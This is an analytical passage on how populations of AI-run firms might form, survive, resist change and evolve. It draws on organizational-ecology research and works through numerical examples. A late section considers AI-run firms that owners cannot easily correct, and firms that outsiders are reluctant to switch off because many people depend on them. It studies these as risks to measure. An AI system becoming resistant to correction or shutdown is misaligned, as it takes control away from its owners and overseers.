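High-propensity applications, which tend to lead to a payroll, made up 28 percent of all business applications in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026). This category is broader than applicants who plan to hire, since it also includes corporations and people buying a business, according to FRED's *High-Propensity Business Applications*. The share of applicants who plan to hire could fall because AI-run firms are multiplying, or because more people are registering side businesses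 that will never open.

Counting companies that describe themselves as AI businesses doesn't help much in estimating the founding rate of AI-run firms. Britain registered 3,183 "AI" companies in the first nine months of 2026, up 29 percent (Ingham, 2026, *3,183 'AI' companies registered in UK in first nine months of 2026*). But a company with AI in its name may be a consultancy run entirely by people, while an AI-run bookkeeper may have an ordinary name. An investigator has to sample new registrations and check which are AI-run firms that have begun operating.

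### Customers, computing power and identical copies

Demand limits the number of firms that can survive, even when founding is cheap. Suppose that 8,000 online shops want a bookkeeper, and each AI-run bookkeeping firm needs 40 of them to cover its computing costs. At most 200 firms can break even, however little it costs to register another. If computing costs halve, each firm needs only 20 shops, and the limit rises to 400. In the density model, γ must fall to a quarter of its value for the steady population to double. Halving computing costs would therefore add more firms in this example than making firms a hundred times easier to found.

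Existing AI-run businesses suggest that customers and computing power both matter as limits. Andon Labs' fifteen online businesses found few customers, and Mona's café struggled to cover its AI fees. AI-run firms in every line of business need computing power, even when they serve different customers. If supply is tight, a boom in AI-run shops could therefore raise costs for AI-run bookkeepers, and an investigator who counted only bookkeepers would miss the cause of their closures.

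Firms also compete more when they are alike. Núñez Nickel and Moyano Fuentes describe studies, including one of day care centers in Toronto, that distinguished organizations in the same niche from those in different niches. Mortality was higher when more organizations shared a niche. Those in different niches could help one another by offering services that customers wanted together.

Copies of an AI-run firm that use the same model and instructions to pursue the same customers occupy the same niche. If that made γ four times as large, the population in the worked example would settle at 186 firms, fewer than the original 215, even if founding were a hundred times easier. Each firm would last only about ten months. Owners could avoid much of this competition by having each copy work in a different town, language or trade.

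The existing businesses are too few to show how strong crowding will be. Even if all thirty or so belonged to one population, crowding at the example's value of γ would lower the founding rate by only about 2 percent, which is too little to detect. Until a population of AI-run firms has grown much larger, any estimate of its ceiling will have to use a value of γ from other kinds of organizations.

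The dates of founding, at least, should be more precise than those for unions. Hannan and Freeman had exact dates for slightly less than half of their foundings and assigned the others a random day in the right year, whereas server logs can record the launch of an AI-run firm to the second. But launches by one owner, like closures by one owner, are not independent. A model that treated a hundred of them as separate decisions would exaggerate the effect of familiarity, because the early firms would appear to have encouraged the later ones. The investigator should therefore make separate estimates of how often owners decide to launch firms and how many they create each time.

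## Separating the effects of size, growth and age on survival

In most populations researchers have measured, older and larger firms close less often than young and small ones. Size or experience may protect a firm, or the firms most likely to fail may have closed before becoming old or large. If size itself protects, AI-run firms that grow for any reason will tend to last. If the weak firms have instead closed early, the survivors share some trait that nobody has yet identified.

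### Gibrat's law and the liabilities of youth and smallness

In 1931 the French economist Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's percentage growth does not depend on its size. Writing *S* for size and ε for a random growth rate drawn from the same distribution for every firm:

next year's size = S·(1 + ε)

Under Gibrat's law, a bookkeeping firm with 500 customers is as likely to grow by a tenth as one with 20.

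The law also means that luck alone can produce very large firms. Suppose 1,024 identical firms start with 100 customers each, and each has an even chance every year of growing by 25 percent or shrinking by 20 percent. After ten years, about one firm will have grown every year and will serve 931 customers, while about one will have shrunk every year and will serve 11. A few very large AI-run firms would therefore be poor evidence that competition favors a drive to grow.

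Sociologists have concentrated on death rates. In 1965 Arthur Stinchcombe proposed that young organizations fail more often because they are still learning their work and have few established relationships, which he called the liability of newness. In 1990 Josef Brüderl and Rudolf Schüssler studied West German businesses and found a liability of adolescence instead. Start-up money protects a new firm for a while, and its risk of failure peaks after the money runs out. Small firms also fail more often at any age because they have less to fall back on in a bad year, a pattern called the liability of smallness.

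The newness hypothesis predicts a hazard that falls from the first day, while the adolescence hypothesis predicts one that rises before it falls. If smallness were the whole explanation, age would make no difference among firms of the same size. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) explains that old age may also bring risks, as firms accumulate rules and stale relationships or become specialized in things that customers no longer want.

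### Measurements of size and age

Evans (1987), in *The Relationship between Firm Growth, Size, and Age*, studied all the firms operating in 100 American manufacturing industries. Older firms were less likely to fail, and they grew more slowly and less erratically. Small firms grew faster than large ones, contrary to Gibrat's law, but the law came closer to holding among large firms. Hall (1987), in *The Relationship between Firm Size and Firm Growth*, found much the same among listed manufacturers. The evidence against the law was weak for the smaller companies and absent for the larger ones.

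Both economists had to allow for a bias that makes small firms seem to grow faster than they do. Suppose small firms start with 10 customers and large ones with 100, and every firm is equally likely to gain or lose half its customers. A firm closes if it falls to five customers. Average growth is zero at both sizes, so Gibrat's law holds. But the small firms that shrink close, so anyone who measures only survivors will find that small firms grew by 50 percent on average and large ones not at all. In Evans's data, small firms still grew faster after a correction for this bias.

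In *Who Creates Jobs*, Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda (2013) used U.S. Census Bureau records and found no systematic relationship between firm size and growth once they controlled for age. Small firms had appeared to grow faster because many of them were young.

Both size and age seem to affect survival. Dunne, Roberts and Samuelson (1989), in *The Growth and Failure of U. S. Manufacturing Plants*, followed more than 200,000 plants that opened between 1967 and 1977 and found that failure rates fell with both size and age. Geurts and Van Biesebroeck (2014), in *Job creation, firm creation, and de novo entry*, found the same among Belgian firms founded between 2004 and 2011, after removing false births and deaths. A firm that changes its registration number looks like one closure and one founding, so they checked whether workers had moved together from the old number to the new one. AI-run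 firms may have no workers, in which case an investigator would have to trace customers, contracts and software instead.

Dror Poleg calculated from U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics data on manufacturing that the smallest establishments accounted for 77.1 percent of closures. That share alone does not measure their risk of closing, since they could also be 77.1 percent of all establishments. Poleg's comparison by age measures risk because it divides closures by the number of establishments in each group. Young establishments closed at nearly four times the rate of those that had operated for a decade or more.

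Among listed companies, age makes much less difference. Daepp and colleagues examined more than 25,000 listed North American companies between 1950 and 2009 and found that a company's risk of dying stayed roughly constant as it aged, with half of a typical group gone after about ten years. But they dated each company's birth from its first sales report in a database of listed companies, so their data omit the early years, when newness should matter most. Most of the deaths were also not failures. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45 percent, and bankruptcies and liquidations for 8 percent.

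When Daepp and colleagues left out companies that were still alive in 2009, half of the rest appeared to die within seven years. Including them raised this estimate to between 10.5 and 12 years. The hazard was also less constant than the main result suggests. The curve they fitted to the full data levels off with about 7.5 percent of companies still alive, which implies that the hazard fell from about 0.07 a year at the start to about 0.04 after thirty years.

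Lifespans also depend on when a company started. Rene Bakker and Matthew Josefy studied nearly 32,000 listed American companies and found that half of those from the 1960s reached their twentieth year, compared with 20 percent of those from the 1990s (Carrier Management, 2018). These figures correspond to average hazards of about 0.035 and 0.08 a year. Some of the difference could come from poor early records, since Daepp and colleagues found almost no deaths in the first twenty years of their database and took this as a sign of survivor bias.

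Researchers could easily confuse age with starting date in the same way when they study AI-run firms, because the oldest firms will have started with the weakest models. If firms launched in 2028 outlive firms launched in 2026, the reason may be better models. Researchers should compare firms launched within the same few months and record every later change of model.

### A falling hazard although no firm becomes safer

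A falling hazard is poor evidence that firms learn, as the earlier example of fragile and sturdy firms shows. Suppose 1,000 firms open together, half of them fragile, with a constant hazard of 0.5 a year, and half sturdy, with a constant hazard of 0.1.

| Start of year | Fragile firms | Sturdy firms | All firms | Hazard during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 250 | 450 | 700 | 0.24 |
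| 3 | 125 | 405 | 530 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 62 | 364 | 427 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 31 | 328 | 359 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 16 | 295 | 311 | 0.12 |

Small differences in the totals are due to rounding. After five years the pooled hazard has fallen from 0.30 to 0.12, as expected under the liability of newness, even though no firm has learned anything. The cause is unobserved heterogeneity, meaning differences between firms that the data do not record.

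The economist Boyan Jovanovic built a theory on a similar idea in 1982. In his theory, owners learn how efficient their firms are only by running them. The efficient firms then expand and the inefficient ones close. Evans (1987), in *Tests of Alternative Theories of Firm Growth*, found that growth slowed with age among American manufacturers, as this theory predicts. Frankish, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Do entrepreneurs really learn*, used the three-year survival of 6,671 new firms to test whether owners improve with experience, and found little support in any of their three tests.

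One test for heterogeneity is to group the firms by traits recorded at launch and calculate each group's hazard. If the fragile firms in the table were the ones that opened without a paying customer, grouping by that trait would give flat hazards of 0.5 and 0.1, and the apparent effect of age would disappear. If the hazard still fell within each group, either age improves survival or the firms in each group differ in some other trait that affects it.

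Another approach is a frailty model, in which each firm's hazard is a common value *h* multiplied by a number that the investigator cannot observe. If these multipliers average 1, have variance θ and follow a gamma distribution (a standard curve for positive quantities), then after *t* years:

pooled hazard = h / (1 + θht)

With *h* = 0.3 and θ = 1, the pooled hazard again falls from 0.30 to 0.12 in five years. But identical firms that all became safer at this rate would produce the same curve. Data with only one lifetime per firm can't separate the two explanations without further assumptions.

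Copies of AI-run firms offer a way to separate the effect of age from differences between firms at birth, since the same blueprint can be launched many times. Suppose a firm and its copy are always of the same type, as in the table. If the first firm closes within a year of launch, it was probably fragile, and its copy has a 43 percent chance of closing in its own first year. If the first firm survives the year, the copy's chance is 24 percent. If firms were all alike at birth and grew safer with age, the chance would be 30 percent in both cases.

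The copies must have different owners and launch dates so that their closures are independent. An experiment would be even better. An owner could give the memory and instructions of a three-year-old firm to randomly chosen new firms and see whether they survived more often than the other new firms.

If heterogeneity explains the falling hazard, selection has already taken place. In the table, sturdy firms rise from 50 to 95 percent of the group by the start of the sixth year. The investigator then has to find out what makes those firms sturdy.

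### Whether growth makes firms safer

Growing firms survive more often than others. Bruce Phillips and Bruce Kirchhoff reported in 1989 that 39.8 percent of new small American firms survived for six years, compared with 65 percent of those that added one employee and 77.5 percent of those that grew fast. These figures exaggerate the benefit of growth because surviving also gives firms more time to grow. A firm that closed after six months had little time to hire anyone.

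*Growth Paths and Survival Chances* (Coad, Frankish and colleagues, 2011) avoided this problem by measuring growth first and survival afterwards. It followed more than 5,000 businesses in England and Wales that began trading in 2004, using Barclays Bank records. For the 2,184 still open after five years, it classed each year's sales growth as above or below the median, then recorded which firms closed in the sixth year. About a quarter of the firms with four below-median years closed, compared with about 6 percent of those with four above-median years.

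A failing firm usually shrinks before it closes, so poor growth may be an early symptom of failure rather than a cause. That may explain the effect of recent growth, but it is less convincing for growth several years earlier. Among firms that did badly in the second and third years of growth and well in the fourth, about 8 percent closed if they had also done well in the first year, compared with about 14 percent if they had not.

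Some firms may both grow and survive because they are better than others. If so, good years should come in runs. But each of the 16 possible sequences of good and bad years accounted for between 5 and 8 percent of the firms, close to the 6.25 percent expected from coin tosses. *Bursting into life* (Coad, Daunfeldt and Halvarsson, 2017), however, found that growth persisted among new Swedish firms, though good years tended to be followed by worse ones as the firms got older. Lasting differences in quality may therefore explain some of the link between growth and survival, at least early on.

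Past growth also predicted survival among British firms of the same size. A firm that had grown to £100,000 in sales was more likely to stay open than one that had shrunk to that level. One possible reason is that the owner of a shrinking business becomes discouraged and takes a job elsewhere. An AI manager instructed to keep trading might not give up, so shrinking firms run by AI could last longer than similar firms run by people, as long as the owner kept paying the bills.

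Growth probably makes firms somewhat safer, because higher sales build up cash, but these studies can't show by how much. An owner of many copies of a firm could measure the effect by randomly assigning extra customers to some of them. The analysis should not adjust for the firms' final size or profits, because growth protects firms partly by increasing both. *Too fast to live* (Coad, Frankish and Storey, 2019) compares this mistake to testing whether beer impairs driving while holding blood alcohol levels constant.

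### When fast growth kills

Faster growth helps new firms survive only up to a point. *Too fast to live* follows 6,578 new British businesses over ten years and divides them into tenths by sales growth. Survival was highest in the seventh or eighth tenth, counting from the slowest-growing, and never in the fastest-growing tenth. The fastest-growing firms were still safer, on average, than firms that were barely growing or shrinking, so the finding is a warning only about extreme growth.

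Dutch studies disagree about whether rapid growth is generally dangerous to firms. *The Risk of growing fast*, by de Kok, Zhou and colleagues, found no overall harm to survival from rapid employment growth between 1993 and 1999. *Is there a risk of growing fast*, by Zhou and van der Zwan, used data from 1999 to 2012 and found that modest growth lowered the risk of closure, while very fast growth raised it for some firms. The effect varied with the firm's age, size and industry.

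Fast growth can make a profitable firm fail when its bills fall due before its customers pay. Suppose an AI-run bookkeeping firm spends $80 a month on computing for each shop it serves and charges $100, which arrives three months later. With a steady 40 shops, it collects $4,000 a month and spends $3,200. If it doubles to 80 shops within three months, it must spend $6,400 in a month when it still collects $4,000, leaving it $2,400 short even though every shop is profitable.

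On these terms, a firm starts to lose cash when it grows by more than 25 percent in three months, or about 7.7 percent a month. If it grew as fast as Skyfall's first business, whose monthly revenue rose to 2.3 times its earlier level in a quarter, it would spend $184 for every $100 it collected. A firm would not have this problem if its customers paid in advance by card, which an AI-run online business can easily require.

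Other dangers of fast growth come from employing people. Managers who must hire quickly often hire badly, neglect daily operations while they train newcomers, and find it costly to dismiss staff if sales fall. An AI-run firm can avoid most of these problems if it rents computing by the hour, although a long computing contract would leave it with fixed costs much like a payroll. It would also still be at risk if it grew fast by taking large risks, such as relying on one customer for most of its sales.

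A high death rate among the fastest growers would not stop them from dominating a market. Suppose 100 careful firms grow by 20 percent a year and each have a 10 percent chance of failing each year, while 100 fast growers triple in size every year and each have a 40 percent chance of failing. Each firm starts with ten customers, and there are enough customers for all. After three years, the 73 surviving careful firms serve about 1,260 customers in total, and the 22 surviving fast growers serve more than 5,800.

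### Which advantages of size would carry over to AI-run firms

Large firms run by people survive partly because of their staff. They attract better applicants, can afford to train them, and have had years to work out routines. These advantages should matter much less among AI-run firms, because an owner can copy an experienced firm's software and instructions into a new one in minutes. The new firm would still lack customers and suppliers who trust it, so the liability of newness should shrink but not disappear. The fifteen online businesses that Andon Labs' agents founded suggest this, since they had capable software from the first hour but made twelve sales between them.

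Size would also need a different measure, because most of the older studies counted employees, and nearly every AI-run firm is tiny by that count. Sales, customers and spending on computing are better measures, and bank records such as those from Barclays already include sales.

Spare cash lets an AI-run firm pay its bills through a bad period, as it does for any other firm. A history of sales should also help it borrow, because lenders know little about a new business and past sales are the clearest evidence they can get, whether a person or an AI made the decisions. But a lender may also want a personal guarantee, which an AI manager cannot give, so a small AI-run firm without a human backer could find it harder to borrow than a small firm run by a person. Size would then matter more for credit than it does now.

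The protection that large firms get from diversification would only partly carry over to AI-run firms. A firm with five equal-sized customers loses a fifth of its income when one leaves, while a firm with 500 loses 0.2%. A large AI-run firm could also spread its sales across towns and trades, but a fault in the one model that makes all its decisions could damage every part of it at once. Investigators should therefore count how many independent systems a firm relies on, as well as how many customers it has.

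The owner's size matters as well as the firm's. Dunne and colleagues found that, after allowing for failures, expected growth fell with plant size in single-plant firms but rose with it in multi-plant firms. Similarly, an AI-run shop with a wealthy parent company may behave differently from an independent shop with the same sales, because the parent can cover the shop's losses for years or close it while it is still profitable.

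Some firms survive because so many people depend on them that outsiders won't let them fail. If one AI-run bookkeeper served 3,000 of a country's 8,000 online shops, its failure shortly before a tax deadline could leave those 3,000 without accounts, and their banks or the government might pay to keep it running. This protection would apply to AI-run firms as fully as to human-run ones, even if they were badly run. It would also make an owner or regulator reluctant to switch the firm off. To detect it, an investigator could compare large and small firms with the same losses and cash relative to sales, and check whether outsiders rescue the large ones more often.

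## Finding out whether organizations adapt or are replaced

Structural inertia might make some firms sturdier than others. Hannan and Freeman at first assumed that most organizations have it, but in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984) they argued that selection produces it. If they were right, the AI-run firms that survive would mostly be those that keep their structure.

### Why reliable organizations resist change

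The argument starts from the premise that customers, investors and staff want an organization to be reliable, meaning that it delivers what it promised on time and at the promised quality. They may care more about this than about efficiency. *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (Kelly and Amburgey, 1991) gives the example of Eastern Airlines, which guaranteed every passenger a seat on its shuttle service. In June 1961 it provided an extra aircraft for one person, and the publicity more than made up for the loss. People also want an organization to be accountable, meaning that it can document how it used its resources and which rules led to a decision.

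Both qualities require a stable structure. A bookkeeping firm that classifies refunds differently every week can't promise a correct tax return or explain one afterwards. Organizations keep their structure stable by formalizing their goals and standardizing their routines, but members then defend the arrangements that protect their interests. The features that make an organization reliable therefore also make it hard to change. If reliable organizations survive more often, the survivors will tend to resist change, even if nobody wanted resistance for its own sake.

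Hannan and Freeman defined an organization as having high inertia if it reorganizes much more slowly than its environment changes. A bookkeeping firm that needs six months to adopt new tax rules has low inertia if the rules change once a decade, but high inertia if they change every quarter. Larsen and Lomi point out that organizations that resist change may still change considerably over time.

The theory applies to an organization's core, which Hannan and Freeman identified as its stated goals, forms of authority, main technology and broad marketing strategy. Peripheral features, such as joint ventures and directors shared with other companies, are easier to change. A university constantly replaces its textbooks, for example, but would struggle to replace a liberal arts curriculum with vocational training. Changing the core disrupts reliable work, at least for a while, so Hannan and Freeman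 expected it to raise the organization's risk of death. They expected the risk to be greater for complex organizations because these take longer to reorganize.

### How one change leads to others

Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, in *Cascading Organizational Change*, later judged the list of four core features to be unfounded. They proposed measuring how much further change an initial change causes. When one unit of an organization changes its rules, other units may be working in ways that break the new rules. When those units adjust, they may create problems for still others. For example, when General Motors decentralized in 1920, its plan did not settle which decisions would belong to the divisions, and changes to product policy, coordination and finance followed.

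The model has two main quantities. Intricacy is the number of further violations to expect when a randomly chosen unit makes a change. Viscosity is the average time a unit takes to correct a violation. Together they give the total time that units spend reorganizing:

expected reorganizing time = viscosity × intricacy

Suppose a bookkeeping firm has three AI agents. The coordinator sets rules for the invoicing agent and the tax agent, and the invoicing agent also sets rules for the tax agent. A change to one agent has an even chance of causing a violation in each agent it sets rules for. A change by the coordinator causes 1.25 violations on average, with 0.5 in each of the other agents and another 0.25 that reach the tax agent through the invoicing agent. A change by the invoicing agent causes 0.5, and a change by the tax agent causes none. Intricacy is the average of the three, 0.58. If each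 correction takes ten days, the average change leads to 5.8 days of reorganizing. If the invoicing agent set no rules for the tax agent, that would fall to 3.3 days.

Hannan and colleagues then assume that units miss more opportunities while they reorganize, that missed opportunities slow the growth of resources, and that organizations with fewer resources die more often. They deduce that longer cascades are more dangerous, which still needs testing. General Motors is an apparent counterexample, because it went on to dominate its industry. They suggest that its competitors were suffering similar disruption. That may be true, but the same explanation could explain away almost any counterexample unless someone measures the competitors' disruption.

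### Whether the survivors become more inert

Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2004) derived in *The evolution of inertia* that median inertia rises over time in a closed population, one that no new organization enters. The effect is stronger when organizations are intricate and when the people who start a change cannot see how the units are connected. An earlier version, *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited III* (2002), describes this second condition as limited foresight. Leaders who underestimate how long a reorganization will take begin changes they would otherwise avoid.

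The restriction to a closed population matters because new firms can outweigh the effect of selection among existing ones. Suppose that 50 rigid firms have a hazard of 0.1 a year and 50 flexible firms have a hazard of 0.2. After five years, about 30 rigid and 16 flexible firms remain, so the rigid share rises from 50 to 64 percent without any firm becoming more rigid. But if a new flexible firm replaces every firm that closes, the rigid share falls to 30 percent, even though selection among the existing firms still favors rigidity.

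AI-run firms may be so cheap to found that their populations are never even roughly closed to new entrants. The theorem would then describe what happens to the firms launched in a given year, but the make-up of the whole population would also depend on what kinds of firms people launch later.

### Airlines, car makers and the danger of changing

The theory's most vulnerable claim is that changing its core makes an organization more likely to fail. Kelly and Amburgey tested this on 136 American airlines between 1962 and 1985. They recorded when airlines widened or narrowed the range of what they carried (passengers, mail, parcels and freight), and when airlines diversified into other businesses or sold subsidiaries. Sixty-two airlines failed, and none of these four kinds of change had a significant effect on failure.

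In October 1978 the government stopped controlling which airlines could enter or leave the industry and what they could charge. Kelly and Amburgey expected airlines to change strategy more often after this upheaval. Instead, airlines became less likely to diversify or sell subsidiaries, and no more likely to change what they carried. Kelly and Amburgey count this as a failed prediction of inertia theory, although inertia also means responding slowly to upheaval. Many new airlines opened after 1978 and the failure rate did not rise, so the arrival of new airlines may have changed the industry more than the loss of old ones.

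The study is weaker evidence that change is safe. It recorded only ten cases of airlines narrowing their corporate strategy by selling subsidiaries, too few to rule out a substantial effect. The data also left out changes in goals, authority and technology, and some of the most important changes of the period, including hub-and-spoke routes and frequent-flyer programs.

Other early results were mixed. Kelly and Amburgey describe a study of voluntary organizations by Jitendra Singh, Robert House and David Tucker, in which changes of service area and sponsorship raised the risk of failure, but changes of goals and structure did not. Heather Haveman found that three of eight core changes raised the risk among Californian savings and loan associations. Across these two studies and the airline study, only five of sixteen core changes significantly raised the risk. Later research was more favorable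 to the theory. *Shifting Gears, Shifting Niches*, by Dobrev, Kim and Carroll, reports that most studies support it, though Carroll is one of the theory's main developers.

The results are mixed partly because a change can affect survival through both its content, the new position the organization ends up in, and its process, the disruption of getting there. The new position may be better or worse than the old one. For example, suppose a group of firms each have a 2 percent chance of closing each month. A new pricing system would cut this to 1 percent, but the chance rises to 6 percent during the three months of changing over. After a year, 76 of 100 firms that switch are still open, compared with 78 of 100 that do not, so the change would look harmful in a one-year study. After two years the figures are 67 and 62, and the change would look helpful.

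Dobrev and colleagues tried to separate these effects among American car makers from 1885 to 1981. They controlled for the advantages of each firm's market position, measured by the technology of its cars, and tested whether moving to a new position itself raised the risk of failure. Moving had no significant effect on average across all firms. When they allowed the effect to vary with size, moving raised the risk for firms making between six and about a million cars a year. The increase was largest at about 2,600 cars a year, where moving multiplied the risk by roughly 1.7. Firms whose cars already spanned a wide range of technology ran less risk.

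Experience made change safer, with each earlier move lowering the hazard by about 3 percent. But it also made firms more likely to move when they had little reason to. While the market was stable, a firm that had moved 17 times was more than four times as likely to move as one that had never moved. Kelly and Amburgey found similar momentum among airlines, which tended to repeat whatever kind of change they had made before.

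These studies support a limited version of the theory, in which some core changes endanger some organizations, especially those large enough to be complicated but too small to absorb the disruption. The studies do not establish that organizations are generally safer if they don't change.

### Freezing, rewriting and supplier updates

In firms run by people, reliability and resistance to change go together because routines depend on habits and interests. In an AI-run firm, many routines are stored as files, so an owner can save a configuration that works, try another and restore the first within minutes. Hannan and colleagues note that undoing a change is often extremely difficult in ordinary organizations. If undoing one is easy in AI-run firms, selection for reliability need not produce much resistance to change.

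But saving a configuration does not guarantee reliable behavior, as Luna's forgotten lateness policy showed. Restoring old software also won't bring back customers who left during a failed experiment.

An AI-run firm can also rewrite itself overnight. If each of the three bookkeeping agents needed an hour to correct a violation instead of ten days, a typical change would require 35 minutes of reorganizing instead of 5.8 days. Customers and banks would still adapt at their own speed. A shop that has connected its sales records to the bookkeeper's system, for example, may need weeks to adjust to a new format. If change is easy, the firm may also change too often for anyone to trust it, even if each revision is harmless by itself.

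Old instructions are also a danger. Hannan and colleagues describe rules that everyone has forgotten because the conditions they apply to have not arisen for years. Suppose a bookkeeping agent must send foreign invoices to a human reviewer who left long ago. Nothing goes wrong until the firm accepts its first foreign customer, and then the invoices pile up unread.

A supplier's model update can change a firm's core technology without anyone at the firm deciding to change it. Investigators should record such updates separately from changes by the owner or the AI system, because they do not show that the firm can adapt. Failing firms often change in desperation, which makes change look more dangerous than it is, but a supplier updates healthy and failing firms on the same day. An investigator could therefore better estimate the danger of change by comparing closures among updated firms with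 closures among similar firms whose model stayed the same. To isolate the effect of the disruption, the investigator could also check whether the update did more harm to firms with long, interdependent instructions than to firms with simple ones.

A firm can also adapt through selection among its own agents. *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* (2024) describes the organization as an artificial selection environment that turns overall profit or loss into rewards for particular people and actions. The book warns that centralized control can narrow the standards an organization uses to judge alternatives. An AI-run firm in which one model judges every proposal may have the same weakness.

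### Measuring adaptation and replacement

The most direct measurement divides a change in the population into the parts due to closures, changes within surviving firms, and foundings. In each of the two populations below, 100 firms are open in January, and 40 of them use contracts that renew automatically. During the year, 20 firms close and 20 open.

| Share of firms with renewing contracts | Population A | Population B |
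|---|---|---|
| In January | 40% | 40% |
| After removing firms that closed | 45% | 50% |
| After changes by surviving firms | 55% | 50% |
| After adding new firms | 55% | 55% |

Both shares rise by 15 percentage points. In population A, 10 of those points come from surviving firms that adopted the contracts, so adaptation explains most of the rise. In population B, no surviving firm changed, so replacement explains the whole rise. AI-run firms can change and close within days, so an investigator should repeat the calculation monthly or weekly. A yearly count would miss a firm that adopted the contracts in March and closed in June.

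This calculation shows where the rise came from but not what caused it. Firms with renewing contracts may have survived because they also held more cash. New firms may have copied the contracts from existing firms, or their owners may have chosen them.

Investigators can measure inertia by recording how long a firm takes to respond to an outside event, such as a new tax rule, and comparing that time with the usual interval between such events. For each internal change, they should log who began it, which other rules had to be corrected to fit it, and when the last of these corrections was finished. They can then judge how central the original change was by counting the corrections, without relying on a list of core features.

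The end date matters because studies often find that the hazard of failure jumps when a change begins and then falls, while the cascade model predicts that it rises until the reorganization ends. Hannan and colleagues suggest that the studies find a decline because they mix the reorganization with the calmer period after it. Logs from AI-run firms could settle this by showing when each reorganization ended.

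### Whether inertia counts as self-preservation

Inertia preserves a firm's features, but not necessarily the firm itself. A bookkeeping firm that refuses to adopt new tax rules keeps its structure until its customers leave. Another firm might replace its software, prices and line of business every month to stay open, which would make it self-perpetuating with almost no inertia. Investigators should therefore measure inertia and self-perpetuation separately, and conclude that inertia helps firms perpetuate themselves only where similar firms with less inertia close more often or leave fewer copies.

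Even then, inertia may be harmless. If customers stay with a firm because it handles their accounts in the same dependable way every month, they benefit from its resistance to change. A firm that its owner cannot easily correct is more worrying. Suppose an owner wants to drop the automatic renewal clause from the firm's customer contracts, but its billing, cash forecasts and bank loan all depend on that clause. Removing it requires a long series of other changes, and some of the firms that try this fail. The survivors are then mostly firms that kept the clause, although nobody set out to protect it. No study has yet shown this happening among AI-run firms. An investigator could look for it by comparing how often firms close after their owners try to remove such a clause and after changes of similar size that leave it in place.

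## Checking whether AI-run organizations can evolve by natural selection

Replacement of firms can change the makeup of a population within a year. But changes can build on one another over many years only if new firms resemble the earlier firms that did well. Human-run firms seem to pass on their traits poorly, while AI-run firms might do it much better because software is easy to copy.

### Three conditions, met to different degrees

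The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Members of a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. A population will evolve while all three hold. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and allowed for cultural inheritance, so firms can meet these conditions without genes. Selection doesn't require scarce resources either. Two strains of bacteria with plenty of food undergo selection if one divides faster, and AI-run firms could undergo it in a boom when none of them closes, if some reproduce faster than others.

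Lewontin later required traits to be heritable, but not fitness. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows why this is better. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height is no longer an advantage. Likewise, if firms with automatically renewing contracts leave more copies of themselves this year, these contracts will be more common next year, even if a new law has made them useless.

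Godfrey-Smith adds that the trait must help cause the difference in reproduction. Suppose firms that hoard cash also happen to have a better pricing tool, and only the tool brings in customers. Hoarding will spread along with the tool, although hoarding does nothing for the firm. This is especially likely when owners copy a firm's software whole, because the hoarding rule is then copied with the pricing tool. An investigator can check for this by changing only the hoarding rule in some copies.

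In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009), the conditions became matters of degree. Paradigm cases can evolve new and useful structures, while marginal cases only partly resemble natural selection. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, lists five properties that help place a population on this scale:

- how faithfully offspring inherit traits
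- how much members vary
- how much they compete with one another
- whether small changes in a trait cause only small changes in fitness
- how far fitness depends on a member's own character and not on outside events, such as a lightning strike

Godfrey-Smith concedes that these properties are hard to measure and suggests scoring them as high or low if necessary. O'Connor objects that a single score can hide important differences. A population in which half of all possible changes have no effect and half have drastic effects may have the same average as one in which every change has a moderate effect. AI-run firms may well resemble the first population, since rewording an instruction often changes nothing but occasionally ruins the business.

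### The Price equation

The Price equation, named after George Price, calculates how far a trait's average moves from one period to the next:

ΔZ̄ = Cov(w, Z) + E_w(ΔZ)

*Z* is the trait, here the percentage of earnings a firm retains, and ΔZ̄ is the change in its average across the population. Relative fitness, *w*, is a firm's number of successors, including itself if it survives, divided by the population average.

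Cov(w, Z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is the average, across firms, of each firm's deviation from average fitness multiplied by its deviation from the average trait value. It is positive if firms that retain more also leave more successors.

E_w(ΔZ) is the average difference between successors and their parents, weighted toward parents with more successors. Careless copying of the most-copied firms therefore does the most damage.

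Suppose half of the firms retain 20 percent of their earnings and leave 0.8 successors on average, and half retain 80 percent and leave 1.2. (This reverses the earlier example of reserve and payout firms, in which the firms that hoarded cash had lower fitness.) Average retention is 50 percent and average fitness is 1. The covariance between fitness and retention is the average of (−0.2) × (−30) and 0.2 × 30, which is 6 percentage points. With perfect copying, the second term is zero and average retention rises to 56 percent.

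If successors keep only half of their parent's difference from the mean, low retainers' successors retain 35 percent and high retainers' successors retain 65 percent. The second term then equals 0.5 × 0.8 × 15 + 0.5 × 1.2 × (−15) = −3 points, so the average rises only to 53 percent.

| | Low retainers | High retainers | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention among parents | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Successors per firm | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
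| Retention among successors, perfect copying | 20% | 80% | 56% |
| Retention among successors, half the difference kept | 35% | 65% | 53% |

The last row assumes that surviving firms drift toward the mean as much as new copies do. If half of each group's successors were survivors that kept their policy, the average would be 54.5 percent.

The gap widens over time. With perfect copying and unchanged fitness, average retention reaches 73 percent after five rounds. If successors keep only half the difference each time, fitness rises linearly with retention, and nothing adds new variation, the average never quite reaches 54 percent. This is because each halving leaves smaller differences for selection to act on.

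Even when heredity is strong, selection may not change a trait's average. Godfrey-Smith describes an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which wealthier people have more children, and the children resemble their parents but tend to be slightly poorer. This exactly cancels the effect of selection, so average wealth stays the same. Retention would likewise stay at 50 percent if every successor copied its parent perfectly and its owner then cut retention by six points to take out more profit. An investigator who saw only the flat average would wrongly conclude that selection was absent.

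### Why corporations may not evolve

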